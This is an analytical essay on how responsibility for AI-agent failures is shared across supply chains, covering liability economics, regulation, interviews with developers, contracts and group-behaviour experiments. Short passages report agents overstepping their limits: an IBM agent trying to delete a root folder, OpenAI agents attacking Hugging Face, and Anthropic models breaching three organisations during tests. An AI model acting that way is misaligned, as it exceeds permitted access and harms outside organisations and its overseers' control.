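A shared log of the hospital's purchases could reveal which illnesses its patients have, and a log of an agent's conversations could contain their names. The orchestrator's supplier may also not want competitors to read its instructions, and the developer may not want anybody to study its model's reasoning in detail. After an attack, other people might learn from a full log how to repeat it.

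Identifiers raise a different privacy problem. If every agent carried a permanent identifier tied to its owner, the companies it dealt with could combine their records and work out much of what the owner reads, buys and asks about. A register could reduce this risk by giving each agent a different identifier for each transaction and revealing the owner only after a serious incident. Somebody would have to decide which incidents are serious, and whoever kept the register would need everyone's trust. Shapira and colleagues also review proposals by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, which include real-time surveillance of agents. Surveillance would catch some failures early, but it would also mean watching many people who had done nothing wrong.

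Companies could also keep their logs private and deposit only a digital fingerprint of each record with an outside body. The fingerprint reveals almost nothing about a record's contents, but it won't match if anyone changes the record. An investigator could then ask for the few relevant records and check that they were unaltered. This protects secrets fairly well, although it cannot recover a record that a company deleted or never made.

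On-site inspection is another compromise. It let METR's team study what had happened inside OpenAI without OpenAI having to publish all its records. But a company that invites its investigators can decide what they see and how long they stay. The team had six days, a short time for more than 70,000 messages and files.

Cost also limits how much detail the logs contain. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* describes three levels of detail, from a light record of every decision to a full record of some. A hospital group would probably keep full records only for unusual or expensive orders. The order for 500 vials looked routine, so the group might well have kept only a light record of it.

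## Whether shared responsibility makes each developer less careful in theory

A company that will pay only part of the cost of an accident has less reason to prevent one. Economists have studied versions of this problem for more than forty years, and their answer is that some liability rules make a careless company pay the full cost, however many others took part. Whether this answer works for AI agents depends mostly on what a court can find out after the accident. The models below assume that companies care only about money, so blame matters to them only if it costs them money.

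### The liability rules

Under a negligence rule, a party is liable only if it took less than due care, the level of care the law requires. Under strict liability, a party is liable for harm it caused even if it was careful. Either rule can make several parties liable for the same loss, so courts also need a rule for dividing it. Under joint and several liability, the victim may recover the whole loss from any one of them. *Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1998) compares this with non-joint liability, under which each party owes only the share of the loss attributable to it.

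Suppose a court holds all four parties in the hospital case liable in equal shares. Under joint and several liability, the victims could collect the full $10 million from the developer. If the law grants a right of contribution, the developer could then recover $2.5 million from each of the others. Under non-joint liability, the victims would have to collect $2.5 million from each party, and if the tool provider had gone out of business, they would lose its share.

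### Why a share of the loss is too little

The best-known version of the worry is about workers. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) analysed free riding in teams that share what they produce. Suppose three partners split their firm's income equally, and each could bring in another $300 by giving up a free evening that she values at $150. Each would keep only $100 of the $300 she brought in, so she goes home. If all three stayed, each would receive $300 and be better off, but each does better still by leaving while the others work.

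Border's lecture notes, *Moral hazard in teams*, give a short version of the mathematics. The team does best when each member works until the last bit of effort adds only as much income as it costs her. She will choose that point herself only if she receives every dollar that the last bit adds, so each member would need 100% of any additional dollar. But if the members divide all the income among themselves, their shares of an additional dollar add up to 100%, so they cannot each receive 100% unless the team has only one member. Border calls this a "fake proof" because it covers only smooth sharing rules, and follows it with a better one that does not rely on smoothness.

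The same reasoning applies to a harm, with losses in place of income. A party that bears a share s of a loss L takes a precaution costing c only if

s × (fall in the probability of the loss) × L > c

For society, the precaution is worth taking whenever the fall in probability times L exceeds c. The two tests differ only in the share s.

Some invented figures for the hospital case show how much this difference can matter. Suppose that each of the four precautions costs $150,000 and deals with a separate source of error, so that each lowers the probability of the $10 million shortage by 4 percentage points. The probability is 2% if all four parties take care and 18% if none does. Each precaution then prevents an average of $400,000 in harm. But each party bears only a quarter of the loss, so it would save an average of $100,000 by spending $150,000, and none of the four takes care. Expected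 harm is therefore $1.8 million. With all four precautions, the total would be $800,000, made up of $200,000 in expected harm and $600,000 for the precautions, so the parties' individually sensible decisions waste an average of $1 million.

The precaution is worth its cost to a party only if that party bears more than 37.5% of the loss. Two parties with equal shares would both take it, but if three parties shared the loss equally, none would. Dividing the loss unequally among four parties doesn't solve the problem, because at most two of them can bear more than 37.5% of the $10 million.

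Holmstrom's remedy is to stop requiring the shares to add up to the total. Someone outside the team must administer a scheme in which the members can together lose more than the team's result would cost them. In the hospital case, each party would have to expect to lose more than $3.75 million after a shortage. Together they would expect to lose over $15 million, although the victims lost only $10 million. A regulator could collect the rest in fines. Holmstrom thought this need for an outsider gave firms with partly separate owners an advantage over partnerships that divide everything among their members. A chain of AI suppliers is more like the partnership, since nobody owns the chain.

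Later work found ways around the result. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, examined a "massacre" contract, which punishes every member except one when the team does badly. In the hospital case, three parties might pay $9 million each, with $10 million going to the victims and $17 million to the fourth party, chosen by lot. Each party's average cost is still $2.5 million, but a cautious company would fear the $9 million bill more than it would value the chance of winning $17 million, so it might take care after all. Courts are unlikely to adopt such schemes, since this one would award $17 million to a possible wrongdoer at random.

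A more practical solution is to measure more than the final loss. *Joint Production in Teams* considers teams whose output has several separate dimensions. If each of the n members makes one kind of choice, then, except in unusual cases, a scheme that divides exactly what the team produces can lead to the best effort if and only if the output has more than n/(n − 1) dimensions. For four parties this is 4/3, so two separate measurements might be enough. If each party made two kinds of choice, the figure would double to 8/3 and the scheme would need three measurements. In the hospital case, a court might look at how many ambiguous messages passed between the agents as well as the size of the loss. This result is encouraging for anyone designing records, because the measurements don't have to identify a culprit directly.

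### The reply from the economics of negligence

The calculation with quarter shares assumes that every party pays something whether or not it was careful. Under a negligence rule, however, a careful party owes nothing, and if only one party was careless, it owes the full damages.

This reply builds on an economic model of accidents that John Brown published in 1973. According to *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort*, Steven Shavell was among those who extended it in 1980 to parties that know different amounts about the risk. *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors* (Landes and Posner, 1980) analyses harms that two parties cause to a third. *Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts with Uncertainty* (Golding, 1982) restates and proves Landes and Posner's main result, which is that both parties take due care if courts know how careful each party was and set due care at the level that minimises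 the total cost of precautions and accidents.

The hospital figures show why. Suppose three parties are careful and the tool provider is not. The probability of a shortage rises from 2% to 6%, and the tool provider would have to pay the full $10 million, so its expected payment is $600,000, while care costs $150,000. If other parties are careless too, they share the bill with the tool provider, but a shortage also becomes more likely.

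| Other parties that are careless | Probability of a shortage if the tool provider is careless too | Tool provider's expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | $600,000 |
| One | 10% | $500,000 |
| Two | 14% | about $467,000 |
| Three | 18% | $450,000 |

The tool provider does best by spending the $150,000 in every row. So does everyone else, and all four parties take care.

Golding's proof that two parties will not both choose to be careless is more general. If both preferred carelessness, each would expect a lower total cost than from taking due care, so their combined cost would also be lower. But due care is the level at which the combined cost is lowest, so they cannot both save money by falling below it. At least one careless party will therefore want to become careful, however they divide the damages. Landes and Posner used this result to defend the old rule that a defendant who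 had paid the victim could not recover anything from the others.

A negligence rule avoids Holmstrom's problem for two reasons. The court looks at each party's own conduct instead of only at the result. And when every party has been careful, the victims bear the loss, so the parties' shares of the loss do not always have to add up to 100%. The drawback is that victims then go uncompensated. In the hospital case, they would bear an expected loss of $200,000 from the remaining 2% risk.

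The reply also depends on joint and several liability, or something like it. Under non-joint liability, as Kornhauser and Revesz note, when only one party is careless, it pays only its own share, and the victim can't recover the rest from parties that did nothing wrong. If the tool provider's share were a quarter, its expected payment would fall from $600,000 to $150,000, which is exactly what the precaution costs, so the provider would gain nothing by taking it.

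### Why strict liability can be weaker

Strict liability gives a company acting alone a good incentive to take care. If the tool provider were solely responsible for the $10 million, it would spend $150,000 to save $400,000. When several parties split the loss, however, each again counts only its own share of the savings, because strict liability, unlike negligence, makes careful parties pay too.

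Kornhauser and Revesz show this with two companies, called Row and Column, that dump hazardous waste at the same landfill. In their model, each additional tonne does more damage than the one before it, and each company pays in proportion to what it dumped. Suppose the damage in thousands of dollars is the square of the total number of tonnes. If each company dumps 5 tonnes, the damage is $100,000 and each pays $50,000. If Column dumps a sixth tonne, the damage rises by $21,000, to $121,000. Column's bill rises by only $16,000, because Row has to pay the other $5,000 although it dumped no more than before. Both companies will therefore dump too much.

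Joint and several liability doesn't help here. As long as both companies can pay, the victim recovers the full loss with or without it, and it doesn't change the share each company ends up paying.

Kornhauser and Revesz describe an alternative proposed by Miceli and Segerson, in which each company pays for the damage that its own waste adds. In the landfill example, one company's 5 tonnes would do $25,000 of damage alone, and both companies' waste does $100,000 together, so each company adds $75,000. Together they would pay $150,000. Their incentives improve for the reason Holmstrom gave, since the payments no longer add up to the loss.

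Someone who wants victims of AI agents to be compensated might therefore reasonably favour a different rule from someone who wants suppliers to take more care. Making every supplier strictly liable would protect victims better than a negligence rule if the suppliers could pay, but in a long chain each supplier's share of the liability could be too small to change its behaviour.

### What the court has to find out

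The reply from negligence depends on courts finding out who was careless. It is doubtful that they can do this for AI agents, because investigators are poor at tracing the agents' failures. Suppose that nobody pays unless an investigation reconstructs the failure, and that a successful reconstruction identifies every careless party. If the chance of success is q, a party that is the only careless one expects to pay q × $600,000. Care costs $150,000, so it saves the party money only if q is above one in four. Below that, each party would rather take the risk, even if all the others are careful.

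A supplier that expects the others to be careless has an expected payment of q × $450,000, so it takes care only if q is above the higher threshold of one in three. Between one in four and one in three, a supplier takes care only if it expects the others to. It is therefore stable for all suppliers to take care or for none to, and a new supplier would probably copy whichever it found.

A court might also blame the wrong party. In the extreme case, the court knows that someone was careless but can't tell who, so it picks one of the four parties at random and makes that party pay everything. Each party then has a one-in-four chance of paying after a shortage, whether or not it was careful. Taking care reduces a party's expected payment by a quarter of $400,000, or $100,000. Negligence with random blame therefore gives the same poor incentive as strict liability with equal shares.

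Courts usually do better than picking at random, and Golding examines what happens when they see a party's care only imperfectly. Landes and Posner thought that uncertainty would not affect their basic point. Golding finds that they are right if the companies know no more than the court about its errors. Suppose the court overestimates or underestimates each company's care by a random amount that nobody can predict. If these errors are not too large, the court can usually still choose a standard that leads both companies to take the right amount of care, although it will sometimes find a company negligent that behaved exactly as the law intended.

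But if the companies know more than the court, how they split the damages matters, and Golding finds that allowing contribution can then lead to better decisions than forbidding it. AI suppliers seem much closer to this case. A developer knows which tests it skipped before releasing a model, while a court may learn about them years later or never. A court that can vary each company's share according to its apparent fault has one more way to reward care.

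Companies also have some control over q, because they keep the records. Suppose investigators would have a 40% chance of reconstructing the failure with good logs and a 20% chance with poor ones. If only one company is careless, it expects to pay $240,000 with good logs and $120,000 with poor ones. Care costs $150,000, so the company's cheapest option is to be careless and keep poor logs. A court could discourage this by treating a missing record as evidence against the company that should have kept it.

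Larger damages could also make up for a low chance of being caught. If investigators reconstructed only one failure in ten, damages would have to be more than two and a half times the loss, or over $25 million, before the only careless party would prefer to take care. Golding notes that the law of accidents usually does not allow punitive damages, and some of the smaller suppliers could not pay them anyway.

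The argument from negligence also requires courts to set due care at the right level. If a court decided that no reasonable tool provider needs to include units, every provider could leave them out and owe nothing. Courts could easily make such a mistake while people still dispute what reasonable care means for AI.

### When one precaution would be enough

So far each precaution has dealt with a separate source of error. In the original hospital case, any one of the four would have averted the shortage, which makes the problem worse. Suppose that if nobody acts, the parties share an expected loss of $1.6 million equally, and that a single precaution costing $150,000 eliminates the risk. The best outcome is for exactly one party to act, but each would prefer that another party did, and if they all rely on one another, nobody acts. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma.

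With four parties, each one's share of the expected loss is $400,000, so a party that knew nobody else would act would spend the $150,000. If it knew that someone else would act, it would spend nothing. When the parties can't tell what the others will do, the natural prediction is a mixed equilibrium, in which each party acts with some probability that leaves the others indifferent between acting and waiting. For n parties, this means

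(chance that none of the other n − 1 parties acts) × ($1.6 million / n) = $150,000

With two parties, each one's share is $800,000, so the chance that the other party does nothing must be 150,000/800,000, or 18.75%. The chance that both do nothing is 18.75% squared, or about 3.5%. With four parties, the chance that the other three all do nothing must be 37.5%, so each party has about a 72% chance of doing nothing (the cube root of 37.5%). The chance that all four do nothing is about 27%.

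| Number of parties | Each party's share if nobody acts | Chance that a given party acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $800,000 | 81% | 3.5% |
| 3 | $533,000 | 47% | 15% |
| 4 | $400,000 | 28% | 27% |
| 10 | $160,000 | 0.7% | 93% |

With eleven companies, each one's share would be less than the cost of the precaution, so none of them would ever take it. Adding more companies makes the harm more likely, even though each of them could prevent it.

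Smaller shares explain only part of this. If each of four parties stood to lose $800,000, as each of two parties does in the table, the chance that nobody acts would be about 11%, compared with 3.5% for two parties, because each has more others to rely on. Making every party pay full compensation would therefore reduce the problem but not remove it.

A negligence rule doesn't help much either. Its strength is that a party that is careless alone pays for everything, but here one party's precaution is enough to prevent the accident. An accident therefore happens only if all four are careless, and they then split the damages. Golding excludes such cases by assuming that one party's care is not too close a substitute for another's.

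A court could require all four parties to act, but they would then spend $600,000 when $150,000 would be enough. It is better to assign the job to one party in advance. If everyone knows that the tool provider must supply the unit, the provider can't hope that someone else will be held responsible, and the others needn't duplicate its work. The outcome is then no longer random, and a contract or an industry standard can assign the job without a change in the law. The job should go to whoever can do it most cheaply, which in this case is probably the tool provider, since adding the word "boxes" costs much less than retraining a model.

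Real precautions sometimes fail, so it may be worth paying for two. The calculation also assumes that each company decides at random, with fixed odds, whether to take the precaution. In practice, a supplier is more likely to have a vague impression that someone downstream does the checking, which affects the hospital in much the same way.

### A safety rule that lowers safety

Regulators can also require a minimum level of safety instead of waiting for an accident. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show how such a rule could reduce safety. In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system and a downstream firm adapts it for a particular use.

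In the simplest version, safety is a single number, and customers pay more for a safer product. The regulator announces its minimum levels, or floors, and the two companies agree how to split the revenue. The developer then chooses how safe to make the product, and the downstream firm either adds more safety or leaves it as it is. Either company can withdraw, and then neither earns anything. Each company's cost is a constant times the square of the safety it adds, so every further improvement costs more than the last.

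Laufer and colleagues prove that a floor of 0.49 on the downstream firm alone can lower safety from 0.5. To see the effect with larger numbers, suppose revenue is twice the final level of safety, the companies split it equally, and both cost constants are 1. Each company then earns 1 for every unit of safety that either adds. Without regulation, the developer adds 0.5 and the downstream firm adds another 0.5, because any further improvement would cost each company more than it earned. Final safety is 1.0, and each company earns 1.0 and spends 0.25, for a profit of 0.75.

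Now suppose the regulator requires the downstream firm's product to reach 0.8. Together the two companies already exceed this level, but the rule makes it more profitable for the developer to add no safety at all. The downstream firm then has to add the whole 0.8 itself. That costs it 0.64 out of its revenue of 0.8, leaving a profit of 0.16, which is still better than withdrawing. The developer earns 0.8 and spends nothing, so its profit rises from 0.75 to 0.8. Final safety falls from 1.0 to 0.8.

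This plan works only because the rule guarantees that somebody else will do the work. Without the rule, if the developer did nothing, the downstream firm would add only 0.5, and the developer would earn 0.5.

| Minimum level of safety | Safety the developer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 for the downstream firm only | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
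| 1.2 for the downstream firm only | 0.10 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.6 for the developer and 1.2 for the downstream firm | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

In this example, a floor below 0.75 has no effect, because the developer would earn too little by leaving the work to the downstream firm. Floors between 0.75 and 1.0 reduce safety. Higher floors increase it, but the developer still leaves nearly all the work to the downstream firm, which makes no profit at 1.2. Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor just below the unregulated level of safety will reduce safety whenever these two companies share the revenue, however they split it. The range of floors that reduce safety is wider when the developer's share is larger.

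The last row of the table shows their more hopeful result. If the regulator sets suitable floors for both companies, safety rises to 1.2 and both make more money than without regulation. This is possible because each company received only half of the revenue from the safety it added, so it added half as much as would have been best for the two of them. This is Holmstrom's result with revenue in place of damages. The companies could promise each other to do more, but the downstream firm moves last and would profit by breaking its promise. A legal floor makes the promise credible, which may be one reason AI companies sometimes ask for regulation.

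Laufer and colleagues also simulated 49,686 games in which companies could invest in performance as well as safety. They again found that some rules backfired and that some rules for both companies made both better off. The rules that backfired were mostly weak and aimed mainly at the downstream firm.

### Why another model finds no such effect

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a similar chain and finds that a minimum standard for downstream firms never makes anyone invest less in safety. The model has one developer and at least two downstream firms that compete for customers. The downstream firms bear the cost of accidents, and the developer bears none of it directly. In Tsoy's example, a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Tsoy reports similar results in an extension that makes the developer liable.

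The provider invests in safety before it negotiates its fees. A safer model is worth more to the agencies, so the provider can charge more for it, but it receives only part of the benefit. It may therefore invest less than would be best for the industry. Suppose the provider receives half of the benefit through a subscription fee, and the benefit is proportional to the square root of the amount of safety data it collects. As long as the agencies still do some safety training of their own, the provider collects about a quarter as much data as would maximise the industry's profits. Together, the agencies would be willing to pay for more data, but they don't because each negotiates separately.

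Competition can instead make the agencies more careful. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, so agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A company in a chain therefore doesn't necessarily do too little. But this effect depends on the agency losing money when its chatbot goes wrong, and customers who never discover that the advice was bad won't go elsewhere.

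Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' results to their simplified treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. Two assumptions seem to explain most of the difference, and either alone would probably prevent the effect in the simple example above.

The two models differ on what downstream firms do when the developer does less. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, the downstream firm adds the same 0.5 whatever it receives, because each further improvement is more expensive than the last. If the developer cuts back, the product becomes less safe unless a rule forces the firm to make up the difference. In Tsoy's model, further safety training costs the same per unit of data, and each agency keeps training until the total reaches a target. If the provider cuts back, the agencies make up the difference without being required to. A legal minimum below the target has no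 effect, because the agencies would exceed it anyway.

The models also differ in when the companies agree on money. In Laufer and colleagues' model, they fix their shares of revenue before anyone invests, so a developer that cuts back still receives its half while the downstream firm pays for the additional work. In Tsoy's model, they negotiate after the provider has invested. If the provider has done little, the agencies know they will have to spend more and will agree only to a lower fee, so the provider bears part of the cost of the work it left to them.

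Tsoy also considers only fairly minor errors that more training data can reduce, and excludes catastrophic risks. Tsoy assumes that regulators enforce their rules perfectly. Even then, a very strict rule could make the agencies stop using AI or drive the provider out of the market.

For AI agents, the assumption about filling gaps looks doubtful. A travel agency may be able to train a chatbot not to give legal advice, but the hospital group could not retrain the model that guessed "vials". It could require a pharmacist's approval, and perhaps a second pharmacist's, but each further check would cost more and catch less, which is closer to what Laufer and colleagues assume. The timing of payment is harder to judge. A large developer usually publishes one price for thousands of customers and doesn't renegotiate with a hospital each time it changes its safety testing. A hospital that notices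 the change can move to a competitor, but whether it notices depends on how well it can measure the safety of a model it did not build.

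## What developers do when responsibility is shared

Economic models can show when a company would gain by leaving a precaution to others, but not whether companies do this. The most direct evidence comes from interviews with the people who build AI systems. Contracts, experiments on individuals and the events of 2026 provide less direct evidence.

### Engineers on where their job ends

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI, from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects on four continents. All but one identified as men. The researchers recruited participants through public email addresses, their own contacts, paid services and referrals.

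Most participants accepted that AI could do harm but thought that dealing with it was the job of someone else, nearly always outside their own team. Widder and Nafus trace this to modularity, which means dividing a large program into parts that hide their inner workings, so an engineer can work on one part without understanding the rest. Modularity is usually good engineering, but it also encourages engineers to treat everything outside their own part as out of scope, including the people the finished product may hurt.

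An academic who worked on a general method for optimising models said that nothing about its use would concern him beyond the ways people can abuse any machine learning. An engineer who had assembled translation demonstrations from existing components did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework, because he had not built it. He left biased translations to the next engineer, who would know about the problem, and thought the client who deployed the service was ultimately responsible. The tool provider in the hospital case could similarly argue that any competent customer would check the units.

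Developers at the end of the supply chain made excuses too. A technical lead at a company selling virtual-reality software to defence clients said that he could "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects" because programme managers dealt with the users. He did worry about his suppliers, because his product depended on a headset from Facebook, which he did not trust.

One participant said his normal week included no time for thinking about responsible AI, and nobody above him had told him to worry about it. A user-experience researcher thought the ethics assessment might benefit from someone who talked to customers, but filling it in was not his role. Elsewhere, teams gave such forms to contractors. Nobody in these examples was calculating their share of a future loss. If most companies work this way, higher damages will make software safer only if a manager responds to the threat of a lawsuit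 by making safety part of somebody's job.

Some participants did act on harms outside their own part of the system. One team removed features that would have made it easy to turn its face-detection software into software that identifies people. Another participant's client wanted software to track garment workers' movements. She watched the client's videos of the workers, whose day ran from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m., and her team kept putting the project off until the client gave up. A third participant's company cancelled a contract after the press reported what the customer was doing with its software. He said company owners act because public perception affects profits.

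### What experts think, and what interviews leave out

Slota, Fleischmann and colleagues interviewed 26 people from AI research, law and policy for *Many hands make many fingers to point* (2023). Participants thought that spreading the design, deployment and regulation of AI over many parties made accountability harder, and that users who did not understand a system could not challenge its decisions. The researchers conclude that developers should build systems that people can question and adjust while using them. The study, which Cisco funded, is useful evidence of how informed people see the problem, but it mostly records their opinions of the industry rather than how companies behave.

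Experts also place responsibility further up the chain than the translation engineer did. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated how responsible various parties were for addressing 24 risks on a scale from 1 to 5. The median rating for developers of general-purpose models was 4 or 5 on nearly every risk. If developers expect operators to take the precautions while experts expect developers to, developers and operators can each say a missing precaution was the other's responsibility.

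The type of harm may matter too. The developers interviewed for *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) left the main responsibility to their users, even when they were committed to preventing harm. But the one who worked on healthcare AI felt directly responsible for the well-being of some of the people using it. An engineer who knew that her stock tool served hospitals might therefore take more care than one who thought of its users as "other software".

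These interviews included no comparison group of engineers who were solely responsible for a similar product, and who might also have said they had no time for ethics assessments. People may also overstate how careful their work is, or understate the informal checks they do. Widder and Nafus noticed that participants often used the passive voice for decisions they could have made differently, such as where "the data input was taken" from. They thought the participant who put responsibility on the client was stating what he took to be a fact, not making an excuse. If they are right, telling engineers they are partly responsible may do little unless someone also changes their instructions.

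### People who build agents

Most of these interviews predate commercial AI agents, but for *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) spoke to 35 people at IBM who build these agents. Each participant ranked five risks relevant to their product. For one risk that their team had tried to reduce, they also drew a diagram of its causes, its consequences and the team's precautions against each.

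Nineteen participants worried about inaccurate models, whose errors accumulate as an agent works through a task. Ten mentioned attacks on the tools and data an agent can access, and eight worried that agents would break the rules set for them. IBM's cybersecurity team had already flagged one participant's agent for trying to find and delete a root folder, which contains everything else on a machine.

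The participants prioritized risks that threatened the product's performance, its adoption or a client's needs. They were more hesitant about precautions that reduced the product's value, delayed its release or fell outside what they saw as their responsibilities. Only the last reason depends on having other parties to rely on. A company that built every component itself would still dislike delays, so the study does not show how much of the hesitation came from sharing responsibility.

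Lee and colleagues studied only one company, IBM, which has an internal AI ethics board, and they recruited only people who had already worked on reducing the risks of agents. The average builder of agents may be less careful than these participants. Even they lacked reliable ways to test their precautions, which often consisted of giving the agent less freedom.

Public documents allow a rough comparison between companies. For each of the 30 prominent agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for eight kinds of safety information, such as internal test results and whether outsiders had tested the product.

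| Type of product | Number of products | Safety information missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 44% |
| Browser agents | 5 | 60% |
| Platforms on which businesses build agents | 13 | 66% |

The platforms depend most on their customers for safety, since they generally offer guardrails as optional modules that customers must set up. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's Breeze, which runs on OpenAI's models and lets businesses configure their own agents. HubSpot cannot anticipate every way businesses will use these agents, and the businesses cannot inspect the model. HubSpot reported that a security firm had tested Breeze but did not publish the method or results. By contrast, Anthropic makes both Claude Code and the model it runs on, and Claude Code was the only product with public information of all eight kinds.

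This could be because sharing responsibility makes companies less careful, but there are other possible explanations. The largest developers have more safety staff and face more questions from journalists. A platform may show its test results privately to paying customers. A company that publishes nothing may still test its product thoroughly, but customers can't easily check this for the 25 of the 30 products that had no published results from internal safety tests.

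### Contracts that move responsibility down the chain

Engineers may pass responsibility along without much thought, but a company's lawyers do so deliberately. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that the big AI providers, many of which are also developers, arrange their supply chains to keep control while avoiding accountability.

Their argument starts from the way companies sell AI. A customer usually sends requests to a model on the provider's computers and pays for each one, instead of receiving a copy. The provider can therefore change the model, the terms or the price after the sale, or withdraw the service. Any one customer needs the provider more than the provider needs that customer, so most small customers have to accept a standard contract that reserves the provider's rights and disclaims responsibility for what happens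 when customers use the service. Software sellers already disclaimed responsibility in Nissenbaum's day, but they had less control over a program once it was on a customer's disk.

European data protection law, for example, puts most duties on the "controller", which decides why and how to process personal data, and fewer on the "processor", which follows the controller's instructions. Cobbe and colleagues report that providers typically claim in their contracts to be processors, even when they use customers' data to improve their own services, which probably makes them controllers. The European Court of Justice looks at the facts instead of the contract's label, but only after somebody brings a case.

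Providers can also move work abroad, where wages are lower and the law is less demanding. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder cites the workers who labelled traumatic text so that ChatGPT could filter it out. OpenAI denied accountability for their low pay and poor conditions because it had outsourced the work to a subcontractor. Widder compares this with Nike's early response to reports about sweatshops.

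This evidence shows the effects of supply chains more convincingly than their purpose. A company may buy a component because a specialist makes it better or more cheaply, and would do so even if nobody could sue. A disclaimer's only purpose, by contrast, is to limit what the company owes.

In the standard business terms they published in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic capped their liability for most claims at roughly what the customer had paid them over the previous twelve months. Both companies offered to defend customers against claims that the service infringed intellectual property, but not against claims for damage caused by an agent. In return, customers agreed to protect the developer from some claims arising from their use of the service. Large customers can often negotiate better terms.

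Such a cap can weaken a developer's incentives more than sharing the loss does. Suppose the hospital group pays the developer $300,000 a year. If the developer expected to pay only the hospital's capped claim, taking the precaution would save it $12,000 on average, compared with $100,000 under the equal shares in the earlier example. Patients can still sue, because they never signed the contract, but they would have to find out which developer to sue.

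There is a reasonable argument for putting the risk on the operator, which knows best how much harm a mistake would do, but it holds only if the operator understands the risk it is accepting. Cobbe and colleagues call the point beyond which a company cannot see its own supply chain the "accountability horizon", and it is often only a step or two away. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that suppliers may not share what they know about risks, most likely because of commercial confidentiality. A hospital that does not know the model tends to guess units cannot sensibly price that risk into its contract.

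Contracts also cannot protect companies from every consequence. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each company can plausibly blame another, but notes that companies also suffer reputational damage from problems that began elsewhere in the chain. It cites Lingo Telecom, which American regulators fined $1 million for transmitting AI-generated calls that imitated President Biden's voice.

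### Experiments on people in groups

Psychologists, unlike the interviewers, can vary the number of people who share a responsibility and keep everything else the same. In the best-known experiment, described in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) put students in separate rooms to talk over an intercom. One speaker then seemed to have a seizure. Each student was alone with recordings, but some believed that other students were listening as well.

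| Other listeners, as the student believed | Students who sought help before the seizure ended | Chance that nobody would help if every listener were real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 15% |
| One | 62% | 14% |
| Four | 31% | 16% |

The middle column shows diffusion of responsibility, as each student was much less likely to act when others could. The last column is calculated from those rates and assumes that the listeners decided independently, which is reasonable because they could not see or hear one another's reactions. Five listeners who each help 31% of the time leave the victim without help about as often as one listener who helps 85% of the time, so in this experiment the additional listeners roughly made up for each person's lower rate of helping. The volunteer's dilemma, by contrast, predicts a worse result as the group grows.

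Field evidence is more encouraging still. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2020), in *Would I be helped?*, studied security-camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten, and intervention was more likely when more bystanders were present. But everyone present at a street fight can see it and can see whether somebody has stepped in. The companies in the hospital case were more like the students on the intercom, but worse placed, because none of them heard a call for help.

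Those bystanders had not caused the emergency, but Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, studied people who could profit from causing harm. In one condition, each participant chose alone between receiving money and saving the life of a mouse. In another, eight participants chose at the same time, and if even one took the money, all eight mice died. Significantly more people chose the money in the group condition. A second experiment, with charitable donations in place of mice, gave a similar result, and the effect grew when participants repeated the experiment.

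People's choices seemed to depend on whether they believed those choices would make a difference. If each of the other seven has an even chance of refusing the money, the chance that all seven refuse is below 1%, so a participant who refuses will almost certainly lose the money without saving any mice. This is the reasoning behind Thompson's "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have". In the hospital case, each supplier relies on others to take a precaution instead of expecting them to do harm, but it also believes that its own conduct probably won't matter.

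People may also behave worse when they delegate to a machine. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid participants according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could tell an AI system how much to favour profit over accuracy, fewer than one in five chose full honesty. They only had to choose a goal, without telling the machine to lie. An operator that tells a purchasing agent to "minimise delays" is in a similar position.

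It is unclear how far these experiments apply to companies. A company can assign one person to check units, write the duty into her contract and ask next month whether she has done it, so it need not depend on whoever feels responsible. It also has lawyers who will consider how a court might rule. But having a safety team gives everyone else at the company another reason to assume that somebody is dealing with the problem. The experiments are much better evidence of how engineers and managers inside a company behave than of what the company will do once its board knows about a risk.

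### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, the boards of two companies faced risks of this sort. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

Both developers then stopped some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run of this type until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says that the company halted hacking tests involving outside systems and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Both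 companies accepted these setbacks in a close race, even though Hugging Face's chief executive had said that he planned no lawsuit.

The prospect of paying Hugging Face damages therefore explains little. Other victims might still have sued, but reputation seems more important. Customers who give an agent access to their email and bank accounts have good reason to care whether it stays within the limits they set. The interviews also suggest that reputation matters, since the company that cancelled a customer's contract acted after press reports, not a court judgment.

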